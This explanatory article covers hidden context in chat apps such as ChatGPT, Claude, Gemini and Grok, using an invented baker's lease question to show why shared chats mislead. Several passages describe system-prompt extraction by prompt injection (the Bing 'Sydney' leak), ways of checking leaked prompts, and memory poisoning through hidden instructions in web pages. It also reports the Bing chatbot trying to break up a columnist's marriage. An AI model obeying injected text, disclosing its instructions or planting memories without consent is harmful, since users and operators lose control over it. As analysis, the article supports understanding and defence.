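# Hidden context in consumer chat apps and what shared conversations can show about a model

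## What a chat app sends to the model and what a shared conversation leaves out

Chat apps such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok let users exchange messages with a large language model, a program that writes by predicting text piece by piece. When a user sends a message, the app also gives the model instructions from the company, preferences from the user's settings, notes from earlier chats, and text from web searches and other programs. People often post their conversations online as evidence of how a model behaves, for example that it flatters its users or refuses harmless requests. Readers of such a post see only part of what the model received for each reply, and the part they cannot see is called hidden context.

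In an invented example, a woman posts a screenshot of a chat in which she asked, "Should I sign the lease on the bakery?" and the model answered, "Sign it. You've done the sums, and Saturdays alone will cover the rent." The screenshot contains about twenty words, but the model may have received several thousand. Commenters who conclude that the model pushes people to gamble their savings may be right, but they may not have seen most of the text it was responding to.

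### The request behind the reply

The app puts a system prompt at the start of the request, before the user's first message. This prompt contains instructions from the company that runs the app. It typically sets a tone, rules out some kinds of answer and describes the available tools, and it can run to many pages. In the bakery chat, it might include an instruction to give warm, direct answers.

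Custom instructions are text that a user writes in the settings and that the app adds to all of that user's chats. In ChatGPT they can run to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. On that page, OpenAI says in one place that edits take effect at once, even in existing chats, and in another that they apply only to future conversations. If the baker once wrote, "Be decisive. Never give me pros and cons," that line could account for the missing caveats. OpenAI also offers controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, so a user can change the tone without writing anything. A custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose, also adds its creator's instructions and reference files, according to OpenAI. The company plans to replace custom GPTs with plugins, according to its *Sharing and publishing GPTs*,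 but plugins also carry reusable instructions and files.

The app can also send information about the user. Saved memory is short notes the app stores and inserts into later chats ("has eight months of living costs in savings"). Chat-history memory is material the app draws from past chats, such as a summary ("compared two leases last week; breaks even at 140 loaves a day"). When the request includes that summary, "You've done the sums" no longer looks like empty praise. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources.

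Other companies have similar features. In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) recorded custom instructions and some use of conversation history in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, though the history feature was in beta on Grok and needed a subscription on Gemini. Grok users can also turn on personalisation based on their activity on the social network X (xAI, 2025). Google lets people import their memory from a competitor's app (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*), so a note that influences a Gemini reply may have come from another company's product.

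A model has no clock, so apps commonly add the current date to the request, and some add the type of device, the language or a rough location. If the app ran a search or opened a file, the request also includes the text that came back. This tool output can depend on memory. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as where the user lives, to write a better search query. The remark about Saturdays could be based on visitor figures for the baker's own street, even though she never named the street in the chat.

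The request also contains the earlier turns of the conversation, which the app resends each time, and it normally ends with the newest message. The baker may have typed, "Argue for signing as hard as you can," two turns before the screenshot begins. Even a full transcript can mislead, because it can show text that the model no longer had. Every model has a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account when it writes a reply. Once a chat outgrows that window, the app has to drop or condense the oldest turns, but they still appear in the transcript.

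All these parts reach the model as one long text. Markers show which parts come from the company, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to treat them differently. The model has no other source of information about the user, and it keeps no record after it replies. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same for the baker as for a stranger. The app creates what users experience as memory by storing notes and pasting them into the next request. OpenAI may later train a new model on users' chats where their settings allow it, but that changes the model for everybody.

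### The reply as a draw

The same request can produce different replies. It is more accurate to treat a reply as a draw from a probability distribution:

reply ~ P(reply | model, hidden context, visible turns, sampling settings)

The vertical bar means "given". The model builds the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random in line with those probabilities and adds it to the text. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ for the successive tokens and c for everything to the right of the bar, and the probability of a whole reply is a product:

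P(reply | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | r₁, c) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂, c) × …

Sampling settings such as temperature control how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Early tokens have a large effect on the rest of the reply. If the reply happens to open with "Sign" when it could have opened with "That", the rest will mostly give reasons to sign.

The bakery screenshot shows the reply and some of the turns visible in the app. The app may display a model name, though one name can cover several versions. The screenshot doesn't show the hidden context or the sampling settings. It also can't show how likely the reply was, because it records only one sample.

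A hypothetical example shows how much this can mislead a reader. Suppose one user in ten has custom instructions that demand decisiveness, and the model tells 80% of those users to sign, but only 5% of the others. Across all users the rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%. Users with the instruction contribute 8 of the 12.5 percentage points, so a tenth of the users receive 64% of the "Sign it" replies. A commenter who sees one of these replies without knowing the user's settings should think it more likely than not that the instruction was there.

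Statisticians would call the instruction a confound, a factor that affects the result and varies along with the factor that gets the credit. Suppose a second user asks a rival app the baker's question, receives a page of warnings, and posts the two replies side by side. Readers attribute the difference to the models. But each company writes its own system prompt, the two users have different custom instructions, and only the baker's app had her break-even figures. Because the hidden context changed along with the model, readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference. Readers who see only one screenshot may make a similar comparison, between the reply and what they expect an assistant to say.

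Collecting more screenshots helps only partly. Individual differences tend to average out over a thousand users, but the effect of the system prompt does not, because users of one app largely share it. The effect of saved memories may not average out either, since people who ask about leases, for example, are likely to have many saved memories about business plans.

A model does not always follow hidden text, either. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-5 Chat custom instructions that Reddit users had posted, and used a second model to flag violations. It flagged at least one violation for 84.6% of the 65 instructions. Two human annotators agreed that there was a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and they disagreed often enough that the true violation rate is uncertain. It was clearer that the model followed the latest message when it conflicted with a custom instruction. A line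 in a user's settings that seems to explain a reply is therefore only a possible cause, and confirming it requires a further test.

### Rival explanations for an odd reply

An odd reply may come from random sampling, the simplest alternative to hidden context. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their web apps five times each, in fresh chats with personalisation switched off. On average, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. For one ChatGPT model on a set of common-sense puzzles, the figure was below 80%. Most of the study's questions have short answers that a program can mark, whereas advice about a lease can vary far more.

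The request may also have gone to a different model from the one the reader has in mind. Companies can route requests by subscription or account, or as part of an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions, without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues kept the subscription tier and network constant and found that which account asked the question had no significant effect, but they could not rule out routing they could not observe. A transcript can also include replies from another company's model, because Google lets users import their chat history from another AI platform and continue those chats in Gemini.

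A third possibility is a silent update, in which the company changes the model between two posts without announcing it. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues waited until every app and API session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds. Two people who post screenshots a week apart don't have this safeguard. Wang and colleagues add that an outsider who notices a change in behaviour cannot tell whether the company released a new version of the model or rewrote the system prompt.

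The transcript itself may also mislead. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot. Users can also mislead without forging anything, by choosing which reply to share. Many apps have a button that generates another reply, independently of the previous ones. If a particular reply has a 5% chance of appearing each time, ten tries will produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The user can then post that reply without mentioning the others.

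### What each form of sharing preserves

A screenshot shows some of the visible turns and perhaps a model name and a time. It doesn't show settings unless the user captures those too. A "temporary chat" label can also reassure readers more than it should. A temporary chat is meant to run without using saved memory or adding to it, but OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose at the start whether the chat draws on existing memories and custom instructions. Only a chat set to "Unpersonalized" leaves them out.

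A data export, the archive of account data that a user can download, contains more than a shared conversation does. OpenAI includes custom instructions in ChatGPT's export. A separate file lists the title, identifiers and anonymity setting of each conversation the user has shared, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. OpenAI does not promise that the export will include the system prompt or the memory text that the app inserted for a particular reply. The export may also lack an instruction that the baker deleted the day after her chat. Gemini users can export their activity record through Google Takeout, as the University of Georgia's *Exporting and Importing Saved Gemini Conversations* explains. That record includes which Gem, Gemini's counterpart to a custom GPT, the user talked to. Account holders can edit an export before giving it to anyone else.

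The API gives the fullest record. Developers use it to send requests directly to a model, normally without the consumer app's system prompt or memory. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues list what an API request contains: the developer's own system and user messages, the sampling and reasoning settings the company makes available, and any tools the developer requests. A developer who logs the request and the response can therefore fill in most of the probability expression. The model term is still partly unknown, because some identifiers, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, lack the date that others, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, include, and no outsider can inspect the weights or servers behind either name. An API log also doesn't record what happens in the app, and Wang and colleagues measured different scores when they sent the same questions through the API and the app.

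A shared link opens a copy of a conversation on the chat company's own site, which makes it much harder to fake than a screenshot. The contents vary by company. A link from a personal ChatGPT account shows the chat as it was when the user created or last updated the link, while a link inside a company workspace can include later messages. OpenAI also lets users share a single response without the rest of the chat, and Google lets them share one prompt with its response.

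According to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*, Claude's links show every message up to the moment of sharing and any artifacts, which are documents or small programs that Claude writes alongside a chat. By default, only people the user invites by email can open the copy (Anthropic, *Share a chat with specific people*). Users on individual plans can instead choose a link that anyone can open (Anthropic, *Public links for shared chats*). xAI explains how to create and revoke a link for Grok but not what the link contains.

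| Company and app | Custom instructions | Memory | Files and tool results | If the recipient wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Viewers do not receive them | The list of memory sources stays out of the link | Supported images and uploaded files can appear; no statement on search results | A reply creates a separate, private copy in the recipient's account |
| Anthropic, Claude | No statement | No statement | Attached files stay private, except within an organisation; raw data from connected tools stays hidden | Not possible |
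| Google, Gemini | No statement; for a Gem, the user can choose to include its instructions | No statement | Viewers can see and download uploaded images; no statement on search results | Possible, except in chats with Gems and for users under 18 |
| xAI, Grok | No statement | No statement | No statement | No statement |

OpenAI is thus the only one of the four to address a user's own custom instructions directly. The sentence on its sharing page that excludes saved memories and custom instructions is about scheduled tasks, which are prompts that ChatGPT runs at set times. The evidence for ordinary chats is in OpenAI's pages on custom instructions and memory. According to the memory page, ChatGPT may list the past chats, notes or files that contributed to a reply below it, but OpenAI warns that this list may omit some factors, so even the baker could not reconstruct her full request.

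Where Anthropic, Google and xAI don't say whether a shared conversation includes anything besides the messages, it probably doesn't. This is an inference from how they describe the feature. xAI's *FAQ*, from July 2026, mentions share links only as something to attach to a bug report, along with the user's account email, platform and browser. An outside reader has only the link, and xAI evidently wants more than that to trace a fault.

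These omissions limit what a genuine link can prove. A ChatGPT user could write a custom instruction that tells the model to recommend signing any lease, ask whether to sign one, share the chat and then delete the instruction. The link and the reply would both be real, but viewers would not see the instruction that caused the reply. Honest users create a milder version of this problem when, for example, they attach a lease in Claude, ask for a verdict and share the chat, because the shared page shows the verdict without the lease.

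Shared links can also stop working. Google deletes public Gemini links after six months by default, and a ChatGPT link disappears when its owner deletes the conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, this doesn't delete copies that recipients have already made.

Continuing such a copy tests the model under new conditions, with the old text included. When a recipient replies to the baker's shared chat in ChatGPT, the visible turns carry over, but the request comes from the recipient's account. Since custom instructions apply to all of an account's chats, the recipient's should replace the baker's, and the recipient's memory may enter too, though OpenAI does not say this explicitly for copied chats. Gemini has the same problem. Google (2026) confirmed in a notice to workplace customers that anyone with a link can continue the chat, with the exceptions in the table, and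 that the continued chat goes into the recipient's own activity record. If the recipient asks "Are you sure?" and the model backs down, the reason may be that the baker's demand for decisiveness is gone. If the model stands by its advice, that is also weak evidence, because the earlier "Sign it" is now part of the text it has to continue.

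## What leaked and published system prompts show

A shared conversation leaves out the system prompt, but readers can sometimes find a copy elsewhere. Users have been getting chat apps to reveal their prompts since early 2023, and Anthropic and xAI later began publishing some of theirs. These prompts show what a company told its model to do, so a reader who compares them with a reply may find that an apparent trait of the model came from an instruction.

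### From the Bing rules to published prompts

Microsoft introduced a chat version of its Bing search engine in February 2023, using technology from OpenAI. A day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to recite its instructions, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). He used prompt injection, entering text that the model follows instead of its earlier instructions. The instructions he obtained included the chatbot's codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing it.

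Outsiders had reason to doubt the list at first, because a model can easily make up plausible rules. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the list might have been invented or out of date. Liu agreed that a date in it looked odd but noted that the chatbot kept reciting similar text. Another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the list by a different method, and the two copies matched word for word, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*. Within a week of Liu's discovery, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the list was genuine.

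Two days after that, the *New York Times* published a long conversation in which the chatbot tried to break up columnist Kevin Roose's marriage. Many readers took the transcript as a glimpse of the model's inner life. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared it with the hidden rules. One rule called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging". When Roose asked how the chatbot felt about its rules, it said they helped it to be all of those things, in the same words and order. When he asked what new ability it would like, it chose seeing images and mentioned that the chat box did not support them, a limit also stated in the rules. Microsoft had therefore supplied much of the wording that, in the transcript alone, suggests contentment and longing.

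McGregor goes further and claims that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online can explain every reply in the chat. The statistics of human speech online could explain almost anything. The list has no rule about love or marriage, and Roose's own messages, which asked about a "shadow self" and invited unfiltered answers, probably did more to steer the chat toward those topics. Matching phrases can show where the wording came from, but to find out what the chatbot would have written without the rules, someone would have to rerun the conversation without them.

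In 2024 a Reddit user typed "Hi" to ChatGPT and received a set of OpenAI's instructions in reply, according to the technology site BGR. One instruction was "Do not create more than 1 image, even if the user requests more." Someone who asked for four pictures and got one could easily have concluded that the model was careless or couldn't count. Another user reportedly used the leaked text to find a way around the limit, which suggests that the instruction caused it. Other instructions required ChatGPT to open between three and ten web pages when it searched and to choose sources with diverse perspectives. A reader who saw the resulting range of sources might think the model had varied them without being told to.

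Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024. xAI followed in May 2025 with a repository on GitHub, a site that stores files and their change history. Readers could then look up some of xAI's prompt text without tricking the model into reciting it.

### What companies publish and leave out

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer chat apps, and xAI has a public repository that is described as holding prompts for the Grok assistant and the @grok bot on X. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, still listed the xAI repository in 2026. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), overlooks xAI in calling Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish such prompts. The xAI repository has not always been complete. In July 2025 xAI blamed an incident on lines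 that did not appear in the history of its published prompts, and Willison criticised the company for updating the files by hand.

| Company and app | Official text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | One version of the core prompt for each current model, some with dated changes | Versions for chats with web search, tool descriptions, text for features such as memory |
| xAI, Grok | Template files on GitHub | Some lines in July 2025; unclear whether the files are still up to date |
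| OpenAI, ChatGPT | No full prompt; the company describes what some instructions are for | The text itself, apart from unofficial copies |
| Google, Gemini | No full prompt | The text itself, apart from unofficial copies |
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | Confirmation of the 2023 list; separate templates for developers | Later versions of the consumer prompt |

Unofficial copies fill some of these gaps. The community collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes texts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, but inclusion doesn't show that they are accurate.

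Even Anthropic publishes only part of what Claude receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude receives the published version only in some chats where web search is off. The company does not publish the versions for other chats. The published text also omits the tool descriptions, which can affect when the model searches, checks the weather or opens a file. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4.7 to list its tools, it named 23, including ones for maps, recipes and sports results.

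Anthropic's published core prompt for the previous version, Opus 4.6, dates from 5 February 2026. A third-party page titled *Claude Opus 4.6* presents a leaked version dated 17 February, which includes web search, file handling and two tools for searching past conversations. The two documents are consistent, because the leaked copy appears to include text for features that the published core leaves out. Willison's separately extracted list for Opus 4.7 also has two tools for past chats, and he thought the tools had not changed since Opus 4.6, which supports the leaked copy on this point. If the baker opened a new chat and Claude mentioned her break-even figure, someone who had read only the published prompt might not realise that Claude could have searched her old chats.

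A later change shows how a published prompt can mislead when read alone. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older one told Claude it could end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, while the newer one doesn't mention ending conversations. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about this, the model described detailed rules for ending a chat, though someone who read only the published prompt could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had removed the feature. The model also said that the app added separate blocks of text for the tool that ends chats, memory, past chats, web search and file creation, depending on which features were on. A model's account of its own hidden context can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

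xAI's files are incomplete for another reason. They are templates, and the app fills them in or leaves parts out for each user. A Chinese developer site reposted the May 2025 version in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!*, and the lines about search and memory there appear only when those features are on. In December 2024 Willison described a security report which found that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. A reader who knows the template still doesn't know these details or which optional lines the app included.

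### Instructions that look like personality

Response length is one of the easiest traits to misread. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic wrote that "Claude keeps responses focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person." In the same passage, it told Claude to give a high-level summary unless the user requests more depth. Someone who shares a model's short answer to a difficult question may call the model lazy or shallow, even though it could have written several pages if asked.

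The system prompt can also vary by device. Copies of a ChatGPT phone-app prompt circulating online contain an instruction to keep most replies to a sentence or two. OpenAI has not published that prompt, so the evidence for this instruction is weaker than for the Claude examples. If it is genuine, a person who asks the same question on a phone and a laptop could get a short reply on the phone and a full explanation on the laptop, and screenshots of the two could be mistaken for evidence that the model had changed.

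Instructions about word choice can be even harder to notice. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", dropped the instruction for Opus 4.7 and included it again for Fable 5.1. Willison guessed that Anthropic dropped it because Opus 4.7 no longer overused those words. If he was right, the prompt kept Opus 4.6 from overusing them and training did the same for Opus 4.7, but users could not have told from the replies which was responsible.

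A model can also look evasive because its prompt allows it to avoid a question. People sometimes demand a yes or no on a disputed subject and post the one-word answer as proof of the model's politics. The Opus 4.7 prompt permits Claude to decline to give a short answer and explain why the issue is more complicated. Anthropic specifically allowed this kind of reply, which readers may interpret as cowardice or wisdom. A comparable instruction in Grok's prompt, added in July 2025, is that "responses must stem from your independent analysis", so Grok saying it reached a view independently is only weak evidence that it thinks for itself.

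Other lines cover how Claude should respond to insults. Willison (2025) recorded that the Opus 4.5 prompt described Claude as "deserving of respectful engagement" and said it could insist on kindness and dignity. Anthropic added this line to the prompts for two other models on 19 November 2025. A user who swore at Claude and received a dignified rebuke might take it as a sign of hurt feelings or pride. The instruction is a simpler explanation for the rebuke, though it doesn't settle whether the model has such states.

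Companies can change these apparent traits quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that Claude's prompts went within months from allowing sexual or violent themes in some fiction to ruling out graphic sexual or violent writing. A novelist who compared two refusals from different months might think the model had become prudish, when Anthropic had rewritten a paragraph of the prompt.

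Sometimes a joke in a chat comes from the system prompt. In one example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample answer, Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, Claude replied in almost exactly those words and drew the axolotl. A reader who hadn't seen the prompt would probably have credited the idea to Claude's quirky imagination.

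Other instructions shape the model's whole manner of speaking. OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 and said it ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other experts. The instructions Willison extracted include the line "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM", along with directions to give hints, ask questions and keep replies short. If readers don't know that a student had turned on study mode, a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing to solve an equation may therefore make it look preachy or unhelpful.

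A line in a system prompt doesn't always have its intended effect. The Bing chatbot was supposed to keep its codename secret, but when Roose asked whether it was Sydney, it replied, "How did you know that?" In tests of Claude Opus 5, though, Anthropic found that safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Even when a prompt has a measurable effect, a reader usually can't tell which line affected a particular reply.

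### How to check a leaked prompt

People extract system prompts by getting the model to repeat or describe the text that comes before their message. Companies often train or instruct models to refuse such requests, and they can block a method once it becomes public. An extracted prompt is a model's reply, so it needs checking like any other reply.

Repeated extraction is a good first test of whether a system prompt is real. If a model were inventing the text, and two attempts had a 95% chance of agreeing on each token given that they had agreed so far, the chance of a 500-token match would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about seven in a trillion. A long word-for-word match therefore makes fresh invention very unlikely, and a match across different extraction methods is more convincing. Willison tried several ways of extracting the study-mode prompt and got the same text each time. But repetition can't show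 that the text is the current prompt, since a model might have memorised an old one, and with low-randomness sampling settings it may repeat even an invented answer.

Comparing prompts extracted from separate accounts helps to show which parts are common to everyone. If a stranger with no custom instructions or saved memories extracts the same paragraph, it probably came from the company. Personal details should disappear or change from one account to another. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the first copy might be fake or the two users might be in different test groups.

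Agreement with an official text is stronger evidence, provided that the model could not have looked the text up, which became harder to rule out once prompts appeared online. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, would not reveal its prompt. Another user got some text out of it, but Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. The recited text could then have matched the published one without being the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy. Confirmation from the company, as with Bing, avoids this problem.

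Another way to check a leaked prompt is to test whether the model behaves as if it had received it. One circulated text was supposedly a hidden prompt that OpenAI adds to GPT-5 requests, even those sent through the API. It contained the current date and set the level of detail at 3 out of 10. Willison asked GPT-5 for the date without supplying it and got the right answer, which showed that something had given the model the date. He then asked about the detail setting, using its unusual name from the leak, and the model put it at about 3 out of 10. The name may have helped the model guess, but he had not mentioned the number.

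The best copy of a system prompt is one intercepted on a user's own computer. Willison did this in October 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, so he didn't have to trust the model to recite its prompt. But consumer chat apps normally assemble the request on the company's servers, where outsiders can't read it.

Even a leak that looks right can contain invented parts. In 2024 a user found that ChatGPT had a personality called "v2", which the chatbot described as balanced, conversational and friendly. BGR got a similar result, but ChatGPT added that its other personalities were hypothetical. A later leaked prompt also includes the label "v2" but doesn't describe it, so the label may be real and ChatGPT may have made up the description. A person could also deliberately add an inflammatory sentence to a genuine prompt. Anyone who repeated the extraction would find most of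 the text confirmed and might not notice that one sentence was missing from their copy.

*ChatGPT 4o System Prompt* (Zei33, 2026) has several other problems. Zei33 posted it on GitHub in June 2026, but the prompt is dated 27 September 2025, so the text was about nine months old by then. Short bracketed notes replace long sections on tools. The text also includes one person's preferred name and job, which the app must have taken from that person's settings or memory if the copy is genuine.

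The same text contains two personalities. In one section ChatGPT is a "warm and energetic AI friend" that should "subtly signal that you care about their state of mind". In another it is a nerdy mentor with a love of science fiction. One or both may reflect a personality the account's owner had selected. A reader of this document who sees a caring reply in somebody else's chat can't assume that OpenAI gave both users the same instructions. Even if the first personality was the default in September 2025, OpenAI could have changed it before the second chat.

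### What users know and want to know

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 prompts to find out what companies and hobbyists put in them. Only 32 came from official sources, including nine from Anthropic and four from xAI. The rest came from popular GitHub collections, and most of these were for custom chatbots with a single purpose, such as teaching beginners German. The researchers coded 41 prompts by hand, then used a language model to help sort the whole collection into seven topics, including the chatbot's role, communication style, values and safety rules. Prompts for both general assistants and single-purpose bots covered all seven topics, so the lines quoted above are typical in kind. The collection may not represent the prompts that people use most, since most companies keep theirs private.

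They then surveyed 109 English-speaking users. Participants saw real examples from Anthropic and xAI, rated different types of instruction, and chose from mock-ups of how an app could disclose its prompt. Before the survey, 43.1% had known that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 11.9% had been unaware. The 45% figure may be too high, since people can easily claim a suspicion after hearing the answer. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 43.1% would be about nine percentage points either way. Participants used AI often and rated their own knowledge at 62 out of 100 on average, so awareness in the wider public may be lower.

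About 68% of participants definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as medical or legal questions. The full prompt was the most popular format, at 27%, followed by a summary of it at 23%. Participants most often wanted the information when they first used an app, when the company updated it, or when they looked in the settings. However, 72.5% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks.

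Nearly 79% of respondents wanted some influence over the system prompt, but only 8.3% wanted to edit it without restrictions. More preferred to set preferences or choose from ready-made options. The survey covered what people would like, not whether they would read a long prompt or change their settings if an app let them.

Some of the participants' worries resemble the problem of interpreting a shared chat. Participants ranked biased worldviews as the greatest risk of system prompts, and one feared "a false impression to the user that the answers are objective and unbiased". They were least comfortable with instructions that give the model a role or identity. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may mistake the effects of such instructions for built-in features of the model, but the survey didn't measure how often this happens.

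## How custom instructions and memory enter a new chat

Users of the same app largely share its system prompt, but their custom instructions and memories differ. OpenAI added these features to ChatGPT one at a time, and outsiders figured out much of how the early versions worked.

### Custom instructions

OpenAI first released custom instructions in July 2023 as an optional beta for paying Plus subscribers outside the UK and EU, according to its announcement. A developer known as swyx soon used prompt injection to see what the model received, as Willison (2023) reported in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. OpenAI had wrapped the user's text in a few fixed sentences about how the model should treat it. These sentences described the profile as appearing in all of the user's conversations and therefore "not relevant to 99% of requests". They instructed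 the model to "quietly think about" how closely the request related to the profile before answering.

Later, some users asked ChatGPT to display their instructions in canvas, a panel for editing documents, and got a longer wrapper. They posted it in a forum thread, *GPT-4o canvas shows extra informations about Customized Instructions*. The wrapper included an instruction not to "acknowledge the existence of these instructions or the information at all" when the profile was irrelevant to the request. The two posted copies differ by a sentence, so one may be incomplete, or OpenAI may have used more than one version.

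Without the rule, a model that knows a user runs a bakery might bring up bread in an answer about car insurance. But the rule also makes a reply that doesn't mention the user's profile weak evidence that the profile was empty. A user who asks the model whether it has any instructions could get a misleading denial, although the people in the thread got the text just by asking.

The relevance test applied to only part of what users wrote. The settings had one box for facts about the user and another for how ChatGPT should respond. In the posted copies, the text from the second box follows a short introduction that doesn't warn that the text is usually irrelevant. The baker's "Be decisive. Never give me pros and cons" would have gone in the second box. OpenAI's current directions mention a single field, and it is unclear whether any of the old wording is still used.

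### Saved memory

Custom instructions stay the same until the user edits them, whereas saved memory lets the model add notes during a chat. In February 2024, Willison extracted the description of this feature from ChatGPT's system prompt (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). When the model sent a message to a tool OpenAI had given it, called "bio", the app stored the message and inserted it into future conversations under the heading "model set context". OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the launch to April 2024, so Willison probably saw an early release.

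The note about the baker's savings could have come from a March chat about budgeting. When she asks about the lease in May, the model may treat the savings as a reason to sign, though she may have forgotten mentioning them.

Notes can also come from someone other than the user. The security researcher Johann Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* that an attacker could make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent by hiding instructions in outside text that it reads. A web page that the user barely remembers might then cause a strange reply weeks later.

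Outdated notes can also cause wrong answers. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for takeaway food that is still available tonight. Relying on an old note, ChatGPT gives the time in Singapore and recommends all-night restaurants there, though the user's trip is over. Anyone who saw only that exchange would think the model had made up the location. Deleting the original chat doesn't delete the note. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that notes aren't tied to particular conversations, so users have to delete them separately.

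### The profile ChatGPT built in 2025

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats. The feature started with paying users and began to reach free accounts on 3 June, according to *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later explained that a background process, which it calls dreaming, had been turning chat history into memories, so users no longer had to say anything like "remember this".

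Rehberger got ChatGPT to list the resulting text on two accounts, mainly using the o3 model. He found six sections.

| Section | What it held |
|---|---|
| Model Set Context | Saved memories, each with a date |
| Assistant Response Preferences | Notes on the answers the user seemed to like, such as structured formatting |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Summaries of interests over months or years |
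| Helpful User Insights | Facts such as name, city, job and hobbies |
| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 recent chats, each with a time, a short title and the user's messages |
| User Interaction Metadata | Subscription, device, account age, local hour, average message length and models used |

His main account had 15 entries on response preferences and eight on past topics. In a test account he had used much less, the topics section was empty and the section on user insights contained only "Nothing yet."

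Willison's own profile covered his programming, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans and where he lived (Half Moon Bay, California). It also classified 25% of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and 7% as bad, with no explanation of what that meant.

He had already noticed the effects when he uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The new picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before. That explanation is plausible because the place name was in his profile and he hadn't typed it in that chat.

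The same information spoiled an experiment in which Willison asked o3 to work out where he took a photo. He then realised that o3 could have learned his location from earlier chats, so he had to start again. If he had shared the first attempt without noticing, readers could have concluded that o3 was impressively good at recognising landscapes.

According to Embrace The Red, the list of recent chats included everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. If a user claimed to have disproved relativity and the model pointed out an error, the next chat could begin with a record of the claim but not the correction, unless another section mentioned it.

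Outsiders made these reconstructions in 2025 by inference, relying on a model to recite its own hidden text. Rehberger saw errors in what it recited. One overview mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, and saved memories sometimes included items from other sections. Willison's matching headings are only partly independent evidence, because the prompt he used named them. The details are more convincing because he recognised his own interests in them. OpenAI's later description supports the main finding that a background process condensed old chats for use in new ones.

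Rehberger also asked ChatGPT three times about specific chats from about a year earlier, and its replies showed no knowledge of them. He concluded that it was working from a summary and could not search the full history. That may no longer be true, because OpenAI has since rebuilt the system.

### Memory in late 2026

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. A feature called Dreaming, which had previously supplemented the list of saved notes, now maintains a broader summary and updates it over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore, for example, later becomes a past one. The rollout started with paying users in the US, and OpenAI said other countries and free accounts would follow within weeks. According to OpenAI, some users can switch back to the older list of notes, so two people with the same subscription may have different kinds of memory.

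Users can now inspect more than Willison could in 2025. GPT-5.5 Instant arrived with a list of sources below some replies, and users now also have a summary page, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains. But OpenAI warns that the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use. A screenshot of a summary that doesn't mention physics therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no record of the user's theories.

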